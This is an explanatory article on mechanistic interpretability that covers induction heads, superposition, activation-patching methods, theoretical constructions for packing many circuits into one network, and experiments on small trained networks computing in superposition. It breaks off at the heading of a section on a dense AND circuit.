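# Concept-specific circuits in large neural networks: how they could be stored and applied, and how modular trained transformers are

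## What it means for a network to contain a circuit for a concept

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's units, together with the connections between them, that carries out one computation. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most of that work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. Engineers choose a transformer's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody specifies what those weights compute. On one view, the weights contain a very large number of small circuits, each for one concept or skill, and any given input activates only a few of them.

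### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions Ada Kowalski and, some sentences later, the word "Ada" appears again. A language model will usually predict "Kowalski" next, even if that name never occurred in its training data. In general, after seeing "A B", the model predicts "B" after the next "A". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how small transformers do this in terms of just two attention heads.

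A transformer starts by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (we assume here that each name is one token). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector is the start of a running sum called the token's residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position so far. It gives more weight to positions whose keys have a larger dot product with the query, then copies a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear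 function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the residual stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the block's neurons.

Induction requires one head in each of two layers. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" acting at "Kowalski" copies information from "Ada", the token just before it. The vector at "Kowalski" then encodes both "Kowalski" and the fact that "Ada" preceded it. In the second layer, the induction head acts at the second "Ada". Its query encodes "Ada", and its keys encode the token before each position, so the best match is the position of "Kowalski". The head copies that token forward and raises the score of "Kowalski" as the next word. A single layer would not be enough because "B" (here "Kowalski") and the second "A" (here "Ada") share no information at the outset, as *On the Emergence of Induction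 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

The mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random string of tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still found the earlier copies. Catherine Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), argued that such heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) complicates that claim. It distinguishes induction heads from "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated in the prompt, and treats the two as separate though correlated mechanisms.

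### Features and superposition

Induction works for any A and any B, so it is a skill rather than a piece of knowledge about Ada Kowalski. At the other extreme, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If that neuron did nothing else, this would be a purely concept-specific circuit, one that handles a single concept and matters little for anything else. The paper adds that real circuits are typically much messier.

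The idea of a circuit came from research on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In InceptionV1, the researchers could see how the weights combined detectors for lines and simpler curves into curve detectors. They also found neurons that complicated this account by responding to several different things, including one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elhage and colleagues (2021)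 extended the approach to transformers, but only ones with at most two layers and no MLP blocks.

One neuron might respond to both cats and cars because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and relying on few of them being active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored this possibility in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

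A small case shows the arithmetic. Take three features and only two dimensions to store them in, and point their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input as the sum of its active features' directions. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function).

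| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One active feature is recovered perfectly, two are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. These errors are called interference, and their effect depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more of the three are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand. If each is active half the time, this happens on half of all inputs. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained represented only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were dense, but represented more when the features were sparse, arranging them in opposite pairs,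 triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It would explain the mixed neurons, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that mixed neurons can also arise in networks with room for every feature. If the hypothesis is correct, circuits as well as features may overlap in the same neurons, and looking at neurons one by one will not separate them.

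Researchers have two main tools for working around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but two autoencoders trained from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input using sparse learned features. Researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer feed into features in the next, but they are tracing an approximation of the model.

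### How researchers test for a circuit

Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network while it runs, because a plausible diagram is no evidence that the network works that way. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input, to see how the network's performance changes. (A unit is whatever a study treats as the smallest part of a circuit, such as a head, an MLP block, a neuron or a learned feature.) *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed every induction head in three language models that had been predicting synthetic token sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Since removing enough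 of anything will damage a network, the study also zeroed an equal number of other heads, picked at random, as a control, and this had little or no effect.

Ablation removes everything a unit carries, relevant or not. Activation patching is more selective. It copies a unit's activation from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one unit's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a unit that represents only the language or the topic has much the same value in both runs, and patching it changes little. The choice of prompts therefore determines which units the experiment can find, and it will miss a unit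 that matters equally to both answers.

Redundancy also hides a unit's importance. Suppose unit C responds if either A or B does. Disabling A alone has no effect, because B still activates C, so A looks irrelevant. Something similar happens in transformers, where backup heads take over part of the work when an experimenter disables the usual head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the original head revealed only about 30% of its importance.

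Patching also needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all units at once from gradients. Let M be a score such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", a the unit's activation, and δ the change that the patch would make. Then:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = (gradient of M at a) · δ

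The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from the current activation, so it fails where the network's response curves. For example, if the score is max(0, a − 1), with a = 0 and δ = 3, the patch raises the score from 0 to 2, but the estimated change is zero because the gradient at a = 0 is zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make the method miss important units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature downstream of the unit, which earlier corrections had not addressed. Adding a term for that curvature, in five small steps, cut the error by up to 82% on an 8-billion-parameter model.

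The circuit that researchers find for a task depends heavily on which shortcut they use. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two fast gradient-based methods on six tasks in five models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

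### A weak claim, a strong claim and four properties

The induction experiments support the weak claim that some behaviours depend on small subnetworks. The strong claim is that a network is largely a library of separate, reusable concept circuits, each of which is always in one of a fixed set of states, like a finite-state machine. Finding more well-defined circuits would not establish the strong claim, because a network might contain fifty of them and still do most of its computation in some other way.

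Apart from the discrete states, the strong claim combines four properties, each of which needs its own test because evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Localisation means that a small, identifiable part of the network performs the computation, so ablating this part reduces performance far more than ablating a random part of equal size. Consistency means that the same units perform the computation on different examples of one task. Specificity means that removing a task's circuit reduces performance on that task more than on unrelated ones. Reuse means that one circuit or operation serves several tasks.

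Li and Subramani found that, for the same models and tasks, a task's circuit can look consistent across examples but not specific to the task, or specific but inconsistent, depending on the size of the unit. For each example of a task, they took the top-scoring tenth of the units, and they defined the task's circuit as the units that recurred in at least half of 1,000 examples. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for any one example. Yet removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With single neurons as units, that gap rose to 29.4 points, but the task circuit covered just 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. Units can also recur without mattering much to the task. For Boolean logic, removing the recurring heads and blocks did little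 more damage than removing a random set.

A set of neurons can also be specific to something much broader than a concept. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning) in six large models. Ablating the top 0.1% of neurons for a domain cut accuracy in that domain by 18% to 26%, compared with 2% to 4% for a matched set of neurons from other domains. This is good evidence of specialisation by domain, but tasks within a domain shared only 11% to 14% of their top neurons. The result therefore does not show a common "physics circuit", let alone a separate circuit for each concept in physics.

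Reuse is perhaps the easiest of the four to misinterpret. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One of those heads gave 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the start of the text than to the prompt, a common pattern called an attention sink. Its presence in the circuits for both addition and science questions is no reason to think the model uses the same method for both tasks. Evidence that two tasks reuse a computation has to show the shared units performing the same step in both.

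Reuse can also make a circuit look unspecific. If a model used one addition circuit for sums, restaurant bills and dates, removing it would harm all three, and a researcher who had counted dates as an unrelated task would conclude that the circuit wasn't specific to addition. The strong claim requires both reuse and specificity, so a circuit should matter for every task that involves its concept and for hardly any others. To test this, researchers need to decide which tasks involve the concept before they ablate anything.

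## How many circuits one network could hold

A transformer with its own circuit for every concept would need many circuits, possibly more than it has neurons, and they would have to share neurons without corrupting each other's results. Superposition explains how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but a circuit also has to compute with those features, often over several layers. Each layer's output has to be accurate enough for the next one to use. Researchers use the term "computation in superposition" for a network carrying out more computations on such features than it has neurons.

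*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposed a general method for compressing many small networks into one large one. Some of its mathematics was wrong. A corrected construction from June 2025 shows in detail how one set of weights could store thousands of circuits and apply a few of them at a time.

### Packing small networks into a large one

The construction stores T circuits, each a small MLP with d neurons per layer, in one large MLP with the same number of layers and D neurons per layer. The large MLP has no attention heads or residual stream. D is smaller than T × d, so the circuits cannot all have their own neurons. The construction assumes that each input uses only z of the circuits, where z is much smaller than T.

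Each layer of the large network is divided into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on. This keeps a circuit's neurons apart, which matters because they tend to be active together. Each small neuron is copied onto S large neurons in its block, and the network averages the copies to recover its value. Any two circuits can share at most one large neuron per block.

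Suppose each small neuron has five copies. Circuit A is inactive, so all five copies of its first neuron should be at 0. Circuit B is active, its first neuron has the value 1, and one of that neuron's copies is on a large neuron that also holds a copy of A's first neuron. The average over A's five copies is then 0.2 instead of 0. If A's first neuron had only one copy, on that shared large neuron, it would have the value 1, as if A were active.

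The weights follow the same plan. For each circuit t, let U be the matrix that averages the copies in one layer, w the circuit's own d × d weight matrix, and E the matrix that writes the result onto the copies in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of these products over all circuits:

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

A single weight in W can therefore contain contributions from several circuits. The construction also changes which neurons each circuit uses from layer to layer. Otherwise the same circuits would share neurons in every layer, and their errors would build up much faster.

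Under the overlap rule, each pair of neurons in a block can belong to only one circuit, which limits the number of copies. Suppose a network with D = 10,000 has to hold T = 10,000 circuits of width d = 10. Each block has 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs. Ten copies of each small neuron use 45 pairs per circuit, or 450,000 in all. Eleven copies would need 550,000, so no allocation could achieve more than ten. With ten copies, each large neuron would serve about 100 circuits. The allocation method in the 2025 version, which spaces the copies at intervals based on prime factors, falls short of this limit.

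### What switches a circuit on

This network multiplies every input by the whole of W, which contains all T circuits, without a central selector. A circuit is active exactly when its own part of the input is nonzero. In a language model, for example, a circuit for French verb endings might receive a nonzero input only when features for French text are active.

Because circuits share neurons, an inactive circuit often receives a little noise instead of an exact zero. The construction requires the inactive circuit's neurons to stay at zero anyway. Some computations don't meet this requirement. For example, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle turns a small noise vector into another of the same size and passes it to the next layer.

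A later test of the construction solved this problem by giving each circuit an extra value, α, which is 1 if the circuit is in use and 0 if it isn't. The circuit rotates its vector only when α is 1, and every layer cleans up α before passing it on:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

Any α below 0.25 becomes 0 and any α above 0.75 becomes 1, so a noisy 0.1 returns to 0 and a noisy 0.9 returns to 1. This takes two neurons. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would preserve exact values of 0 and 1, but it would double any error on an active circuit's α at every layer.

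A selector makes the problem much easier when only one circuit runs at a time. One construction for that case again divides the large network into blocks of neurons, but each block is d neurons wide and the connections from one block to another hold a whole circuit. With D/d blocks, there is room for (D/d)² circuits. An address supplied with the input specifies two blocks and applies a large negative bias to every block except the one that should receive the signal. The method has zero error and needs only two extra layers and some extra neurons for the address. A one-layer test stored 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in 1,024 neurons plus 256 for the address, where dedicated neurons would have held 128 circuits. The method doesn't directly extend to inputs that need two circuits at once.

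### How errors spread from layer to layer

In the first layer, the only error comes from overlap. Inactive circuits pick up some signal from the neurons they share with active circuits. If an active circuit's signal has size 1, this error is typically √(zd/D), ignoring constant factors. In the network with D = 10,000 and d = 10, it is about 0.045 when two circuits are active.

A larger error appears in the second layer. Switching a circuit off sets its activations to about zero, but its weights remain in W and multiply whatever noise the circuit picked up in the first layer. This happens in nearly all of the T circuits, since nearly all are inactive. Most of the resulting noise does no harm because it lands on neurons that only inactive circuits use, where the total input stays at or below zero and the ReLU removes it. But the neurons of an active circuit have to pass its signal, and they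 pass the noise along with it.

The noise from many inactive circuits adds up on these open neurons, which multiplies its size by √(Td/D). The error on an active circuit is then:

√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

With T = 10,000 the multiplier is about 3.2, so an error of 0.045 on the inactive circuits in the first layer becomes an error of 0.14 on the active ones in the second. Each later layer adds independent noise of the same size, so the error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of layers and reaches about 0.42 by the tenth layer. Without the ReLU to block most of the noise, the error would grow 3.2-fold at every layer, or a thousandfold over six layers.

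The 2024 version handled this build-up incorrectly. Its noise estimate was right for a single layer, but the errors grew far too quickly over several layers. Every circuit wrote its results back into a shared residual stream, which is very noisy when most of the circuits are inactive. The 2025 version removes the residual stream, limits the overlap between circuits and relies on the flat part of the ReLU to contain the noise. The main conclusion is unchanged. The number of circuits that fit still grows with the number of parameters in the large network, and therefore much faster than the number of neurons.

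### The cost of using several circuits at once

For the construction to work, its errors have to be small compared with the signal. That gives two conditions:

- for the average error, √(zTd²/D²) has to be small
- for the worst-case error, √(z² · log(T) · Td²/D²) has to be small

Both conditions contain the ratio Td²/D², which is the number of weights per layer in all the circuits together divided by the number per layer in the large network. The worst-case condition has an extra factor because it covers every possible choice of z active circuits. If a network makes n independent random errors, the largest is usually about √(2 log n) times the typical one. There are roughly T^z ways to choose the active circuits, so log n is roughly z log T.

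The table applies both conditions to the network with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10,000 circuits of width 10. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network would hold only 1,000 of them. The last column gives the number of circuits at which the worst-case term reaches 1, where the largest error would be as big as the signal.

| Circuits active at once (z) | Average-error term | Worst-case term | Circuits at which the worst-case term is 1 |
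|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | about 25,000 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.5 | about 4,700 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.0 | about 1,400 |

With two circuits active, the network can hold ten times as many circuits as it could with dedicated neurons, although a worst-case error of 0.61 leaves little margin. With ten active, the typical error is still tolerable, but the worst-case error is three times the signal, so some combinations of ten circuits would produce nonsense. Reducing the worst-case error to 1 would limit the network to about 1,400 circuits and remove most of its advantage over dedicated neurons.

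The number of copies leads to a similar conclusion. With at most ten copies, if an inactive circuit happens to share neurons with every active one, its reading could reach 0.2 when two circuits are active and 1.0 when ten are, which would switch it on by mistake.

The number of circuits a network can hold is roughly D²/(z²d²), so it depends on how z, the number used per input, compares with the width of the network. z can be large by this measure even when only a small fraction of the circuits is in use, such as ten out of 10,000 (0.1%). A network twice as wide that also used twice as many circuits per input could hold no more circuits. Ten circuits at once is a plausible assumption, since a language model may well need to keep track of grammar, defined terms, cross-references and much else to predict the next word of a legal contract.

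These formulas also leave out constant factors, which matter. The hand-coded test mentioned above packed 557 rotation circuits of width 4 into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, a little over twice the 250 that would fit if each had its own neurons. Each circuit was supposed to perform five rotations in a row. An error of 1 or more meant a circuit's output was no better than guessing the average. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than that guess for four rotations, and all 557 did for two. With three active, the average circuit did better for three rotations, but at least one circuit did no better on the first.

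For one active circuit, the average-error term in this test was only about 0.09, so the formula alone would not have predicted so much trouble. The calculation assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. In the test, noise did switch on such neurons, and each one let through more noise, which switched on others. The experimenters called this a "seizure". Their error estimates were accurate only when Td²/D² was below about 0.004. In a network of this size, that means no more than 250 circuits, the same number it could have held if each circuit had its own neurons.

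Superposition would help more in wider networks. If the same threshold applied to the network with 10,000 neurons, it could hold 4,000 circuits of width 10, four times as many as with dedicated neurons. Other kinds of circuit might tolerate more or less noise, and extra layers for cleaning up errors could help. Still, a fourfold gain does not support the idea that superposition lets a network run an almost unlimited number of independent circuits.

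### Why computing takes more room than storing

That idea probably comes from the number of features a layer can store, which grows exponentially with width. Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of sparse features it can store, but only quadruples the number of circuits it can run. Only the few other active features interfere with a stored feature, whereas a circuit in a deep network also picks up noise that passes through the weights of all the inactive circuits.

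The simplest computation that shows the difference is the logical AND of two features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute this as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At one neuron per pair, a network that needs the AND of every pair among 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed how to do this with far fewer in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024).

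Their method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds only when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with a probability of 5%. About 25 neurons are connected to both members of a typical pair. The average reading for that pair then depends on which features are present:

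| Features present | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair | 1 | 1 |
| Both members and one other feature | 1.05 | 1 |
| One member and one other feature | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two other features | 0.0025 | 0 |

The errors are small because few of the 25 neurons also happen to be connected to the other features. The errors grow as more features become active, so this method also depends on sparsity.

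Hänni and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. If the features are in superposition when they reach the layer, the number of neurons grows roughly as √m. The proof applies to very large networks, and its formula is of little use for estimating the size of a real one. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that for a million features, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. Allowing for a reading error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. Taken literally, the formula then gives more neurons than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair of features.

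Errors also build up here if the network computes ANDs of ANDs over many layers. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be separable from their absence in a layer's activations even though no further MLP layer can make their AND separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be too narrow. They therefore require every reading to be within a small error of 0 or 1, and they insert an error-correction layer after each layer of computation to push the readings back towards those values. With twice as many layers, a network of width n can then imitate a network of logic gates about n^1.5 wide on nearly all sparse inputs. For n = 10,000, that would be around a million gates per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

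Error correction of this kind needs a fixed list of allowed values. The vectors in the rotation test could point in any direction, so a correction layer would have had nothing to round them to. A network with many packed circuits could keep them accurate over more layers if their values came from a short list, which gives some theoretical support to the part of the strong claim about discrete states.

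The distinction between storing and computing also helps interpret more recent capacity results. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a stored vector needs for the AND of every pair of features to be readable from it. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give between about 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, depending on how the readout thresholds are set and what counts as success. But each of the 500 billion ANDs has its own readout unit, so the saving is in the size of the stored vector, not in the number of units that do the computing.

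They also found that it takes more dimensions to make the expected number of errors vanish than to make every output correct with high probability, because errors cluster. Many ANDs depend on reading the same feature, so one bad reading spoils many of them at once. A few cases with many errors can then keep the average high even when nearly all cases have none. The worst-case formula for packed circuits treats errors as independent, so it may be too pessimistic if those errors cluster in a similar way.

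### Why parameters set the limit

However good the construction, a network's parameters limit how many circuits it can hold, because they have to specify everything it computes. Suppose one architecture must be able to produce any list of 1,000 ANDs, in any order, depending on its parameters. There are at least 1,000! (1,000 factorial) different lists, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500.

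Adler and Shavit (2024) build on this in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* to prove that a network with m outputs needs at least on the order of m log m bits of parameters. A network with a fixed number of n × n weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of n² bits. With n neurons per layer, it can therefore compute at most O(n²/log n) features (O means "up to a constant factor"). For n = 10,000, n²/log₂ n is about 7.5 million. The bound makes no assumptions about activation functions, and a version of it holds even if the network gives wrong answers on just under half of a specified set of inputs. The bound is looser if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

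Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit. In its simplest form, each output has its own random set of neurons, which receive signals from the two features the output depends on. With a bias of −1, those neurons respond only if both signals arrive. The network then averages their responses, compresses the results again and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. It needs on the order of √m · log m neurons for m outputs, and its answers are exact. This capacity is near-quadratic, compared with the n^1.5 of Hänni and colleagues, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to thresholding after every stage. Shi and colleagues argue that the difference between exact and approximate readings alone cannot explain the gaps between published results.

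The exact answers again depend on sparsity, and the basic network allows only two active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of v · 2^v · log m. Going from two active features to ten multiplies v · 2^v by 1,280.

The Adler–Shavit limit applies to computations that are unrelated to one another, so a systematic pattern such as the universal-AND construction can exceed it. With superposed inputs, a layer of n neurons can handle roughly n² features, which form about n⁴/2 pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that this does not contradict the lower bound, because "compute the AND of every pair" is a single fixed task with a very short description, whereas the bound is for a network that must be able to learn any list from a huge family.

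Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that superposition doesn't extend to the parameters themselves. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, but the number of parameters limits how many independent operations the network can perform. Facts and skills are often not independent, though. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a network could use one set of neurons for everything that leads to "Paris". If language models use such regularities, they could store a very large number of facts and skills in relatively few circuits, each more general than a single fact.

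### From a possible network to a trained one

All of these constructions use hand-designed weights, so they prove that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. In small experiments, what training finds depends on the set-up. Networks in *Compressed Computation* (2025) learned dense circuits for the universal-AND task, while *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained network whose solution more closely resembles the sparse designs.

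Training would also have to favor packing circuits together, and Bushnaq and Mendel acknowledge that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the right way for that. A trained network might also not need so many separate circuits. Preliminary attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, into independent components rarely produced more components than neurons in a layer. If that result holds up, models of this size are far below the theoretical limit.

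Finding the result of a computation in a network's activations also doesn't show that the network has a circuit for it. Hänni and colleagues proved that one can read the AND of every pair of features from the activations of a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Such a layer has not been trained to compute anything, and no later layer uses the results. Similarly, if a researcher can tell from a language model's activations whether a text is both French and about law, that doesn't show that the model has a circuit for French law.

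Other observations are consistent with packed circuits but do not establish them. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, as one would expect if the model corrected errors, but they consider this only weak evidence. The proportion of active neurons does not settle the question either. Few neurons are active at once in the 2025 construction, whereas about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are. However, a network could contain packed circuits and still have many active neurons if it were built from pairs such as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose output is flat at both ends and therefore blocks noise even while both neurons are active.

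Ablation is a more direct test, because it should have a distinctive effect on a network built like the 2025 construction. In the example with ten copies, each neuron serves about 100 circuits, so its role would look mixed if it were studied alone. Yet removing all the neurons of one circuit would destroy that circuit, while any other circuit would lose at most one of the ten copies of each of its neurons. The circuits would therefore be localised and specific even though individual neurons were not. They would also be consistent, since a circuit would use the same neurons every time it ran. The neuron-level circuits that Li and Subramani found in language models were fairly specific but varied greatly between examples of the same task. That result doesn't fit a network with one packed circuit per task. It could fit a network in which each example uses a different handful of smaller circuits,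 but no capacity proof can distinguish that network from one with no separate circuits.

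## Whether small trained networks pack circuits together

A network with hand-designed weights can compute more functions than it has neurons. To find out whether training also produces such weights, researchers give a small network fewer neurons than functions to compute, train it, and then examine how it works. Getting the best-known test case to work took three papers and eighteen months. Stefan Heimersheim co-authored all three, including the second, which disputed the first's apparent finding.

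### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The test case comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues. Their network had 100 inputs, nearly all zero at any one time, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A residual connection supplied the x, so the network's 50 neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

The simplest strategy is to give each of 50 inputs its own neuron and ignore the other 50. Ignoring an input drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had an average squared error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it seemed to be computing every function in superposition.

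Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the good score to a side effect of the set-up. A fixed random matrix assigned each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the same matrix read the outputs back. Random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so. The residual connection therefore delivered each x with a little of the other 99 inputs mixed in, and the neurons had to correct for this as well. Their real task was to compute

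ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that describes the mixing.

The extra term makes a low error easier to reach. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, so the linear part of the task is x/2 + Mx. M adds to x/2 in some directions and cancels part of it in others. Where M multiplies by −0.3, for example, the linear part shrinks from 0.5x to 0.2x, so leaving this direction out adds little error. The network can use its 50 neurons for the directions that M strengthens.

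This fits what Bhagat and colleagues found. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with M's 50 largest eigenvalues, the directions M strengthens most. The network's advantage grew with the size of M and vanished without M. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without the mixing.

### Why the loss function matters

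Lucius Bushnaq, one of the designers of the original network, suggested a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, training the network on the fourth power of its errors. They also removed the residual connection, so that the task was to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. A network trained on squared errors still learned only half the functions. The one trained on fourth powers learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half.

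To see why the exponent matters, suppose one input is 1 and the rest are 0. A network that ignores half its inputs has an error of 1 if the active input is one it ignores, and 0 otherwise. A network that shares neurons might get the active output wrong by 0.2 and leak 0.1 onto each of 60 other outputs.

| Strategy | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore half the inputs (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
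| Share neurons among all inputs | 0.64 | 0.0076 |

When errors are squared, the 60 small leaks add more to the loss than an occasional complete failure does, but with fourth powers they add almost nothing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same kind of solution with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports a similar split across 400 small networks. It measures how many features can be active at once before, in the worst case, no linear rule can recover one of them. This limit rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as networks trained on fourth powers got wider, but fell to 1 for networks trained on squares. Even so, the fourth-power networks were not much better than untrained random codes, and their advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as width increased.

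Language models train on a third loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token. These experiments don't show which kind of solution that loss favors.

### Rebuilding the network from three numbers

In the fourth-power network, each input feature has strong positive connections, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and very weak negative connections, averaging −0.02, to all the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe this as a binary code, in which each feature is encoded by a particular set of neurons. Each neuron helps encode 10 to 12 features. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so the network reads each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

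To check that the list identifies the feature, they moved the activations one feature produced to another feature's neurons. For every pair with lists of equal length, the strongest output was then the second feature.

The network also underestimates every active output by about 19%. This reduces leakage, because a smaller signal on the shared neurons adds less error to the many outputs that should be zero.

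If this description is right, we should be able to build an equivalent network from it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained network's lists but replaced all its weights using three numbers: one value for every strong connection, one for every weak connection, and an overall scale for the output. The resulting network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network. They then also replaced the lists with artificial ones that gave each feature five neurons.

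| Lists of neurons | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Every neuron serves equally many features | 1.67 |
| Random, then adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Equal use and reduced overlaps | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own lists | 1.13 |

The particular lists that training produced therefore hardly matter, as long as they overlap little and use the neurons evenly. This is strong evidence for the description, because a network built from a wrong description would probably have done far worse. The remaining gap comes from small differences between individual weights, which have only a partial explanation. For example, neurons that serve more features tend to have weaker connections, but the weights vary about as much when every neuron serves the same number of features.

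So training can produce packed circuits, at least when each circuit is a single ReLU. These circuits are localised but overlap, so removing one feature's neurons would disable that feature and could also take one neuron away from about half of the others. The experiment also uses only one layer of neurons, so it cannot test whether training would control the errors that build up over several layers.

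### A dense circuit for logical AND

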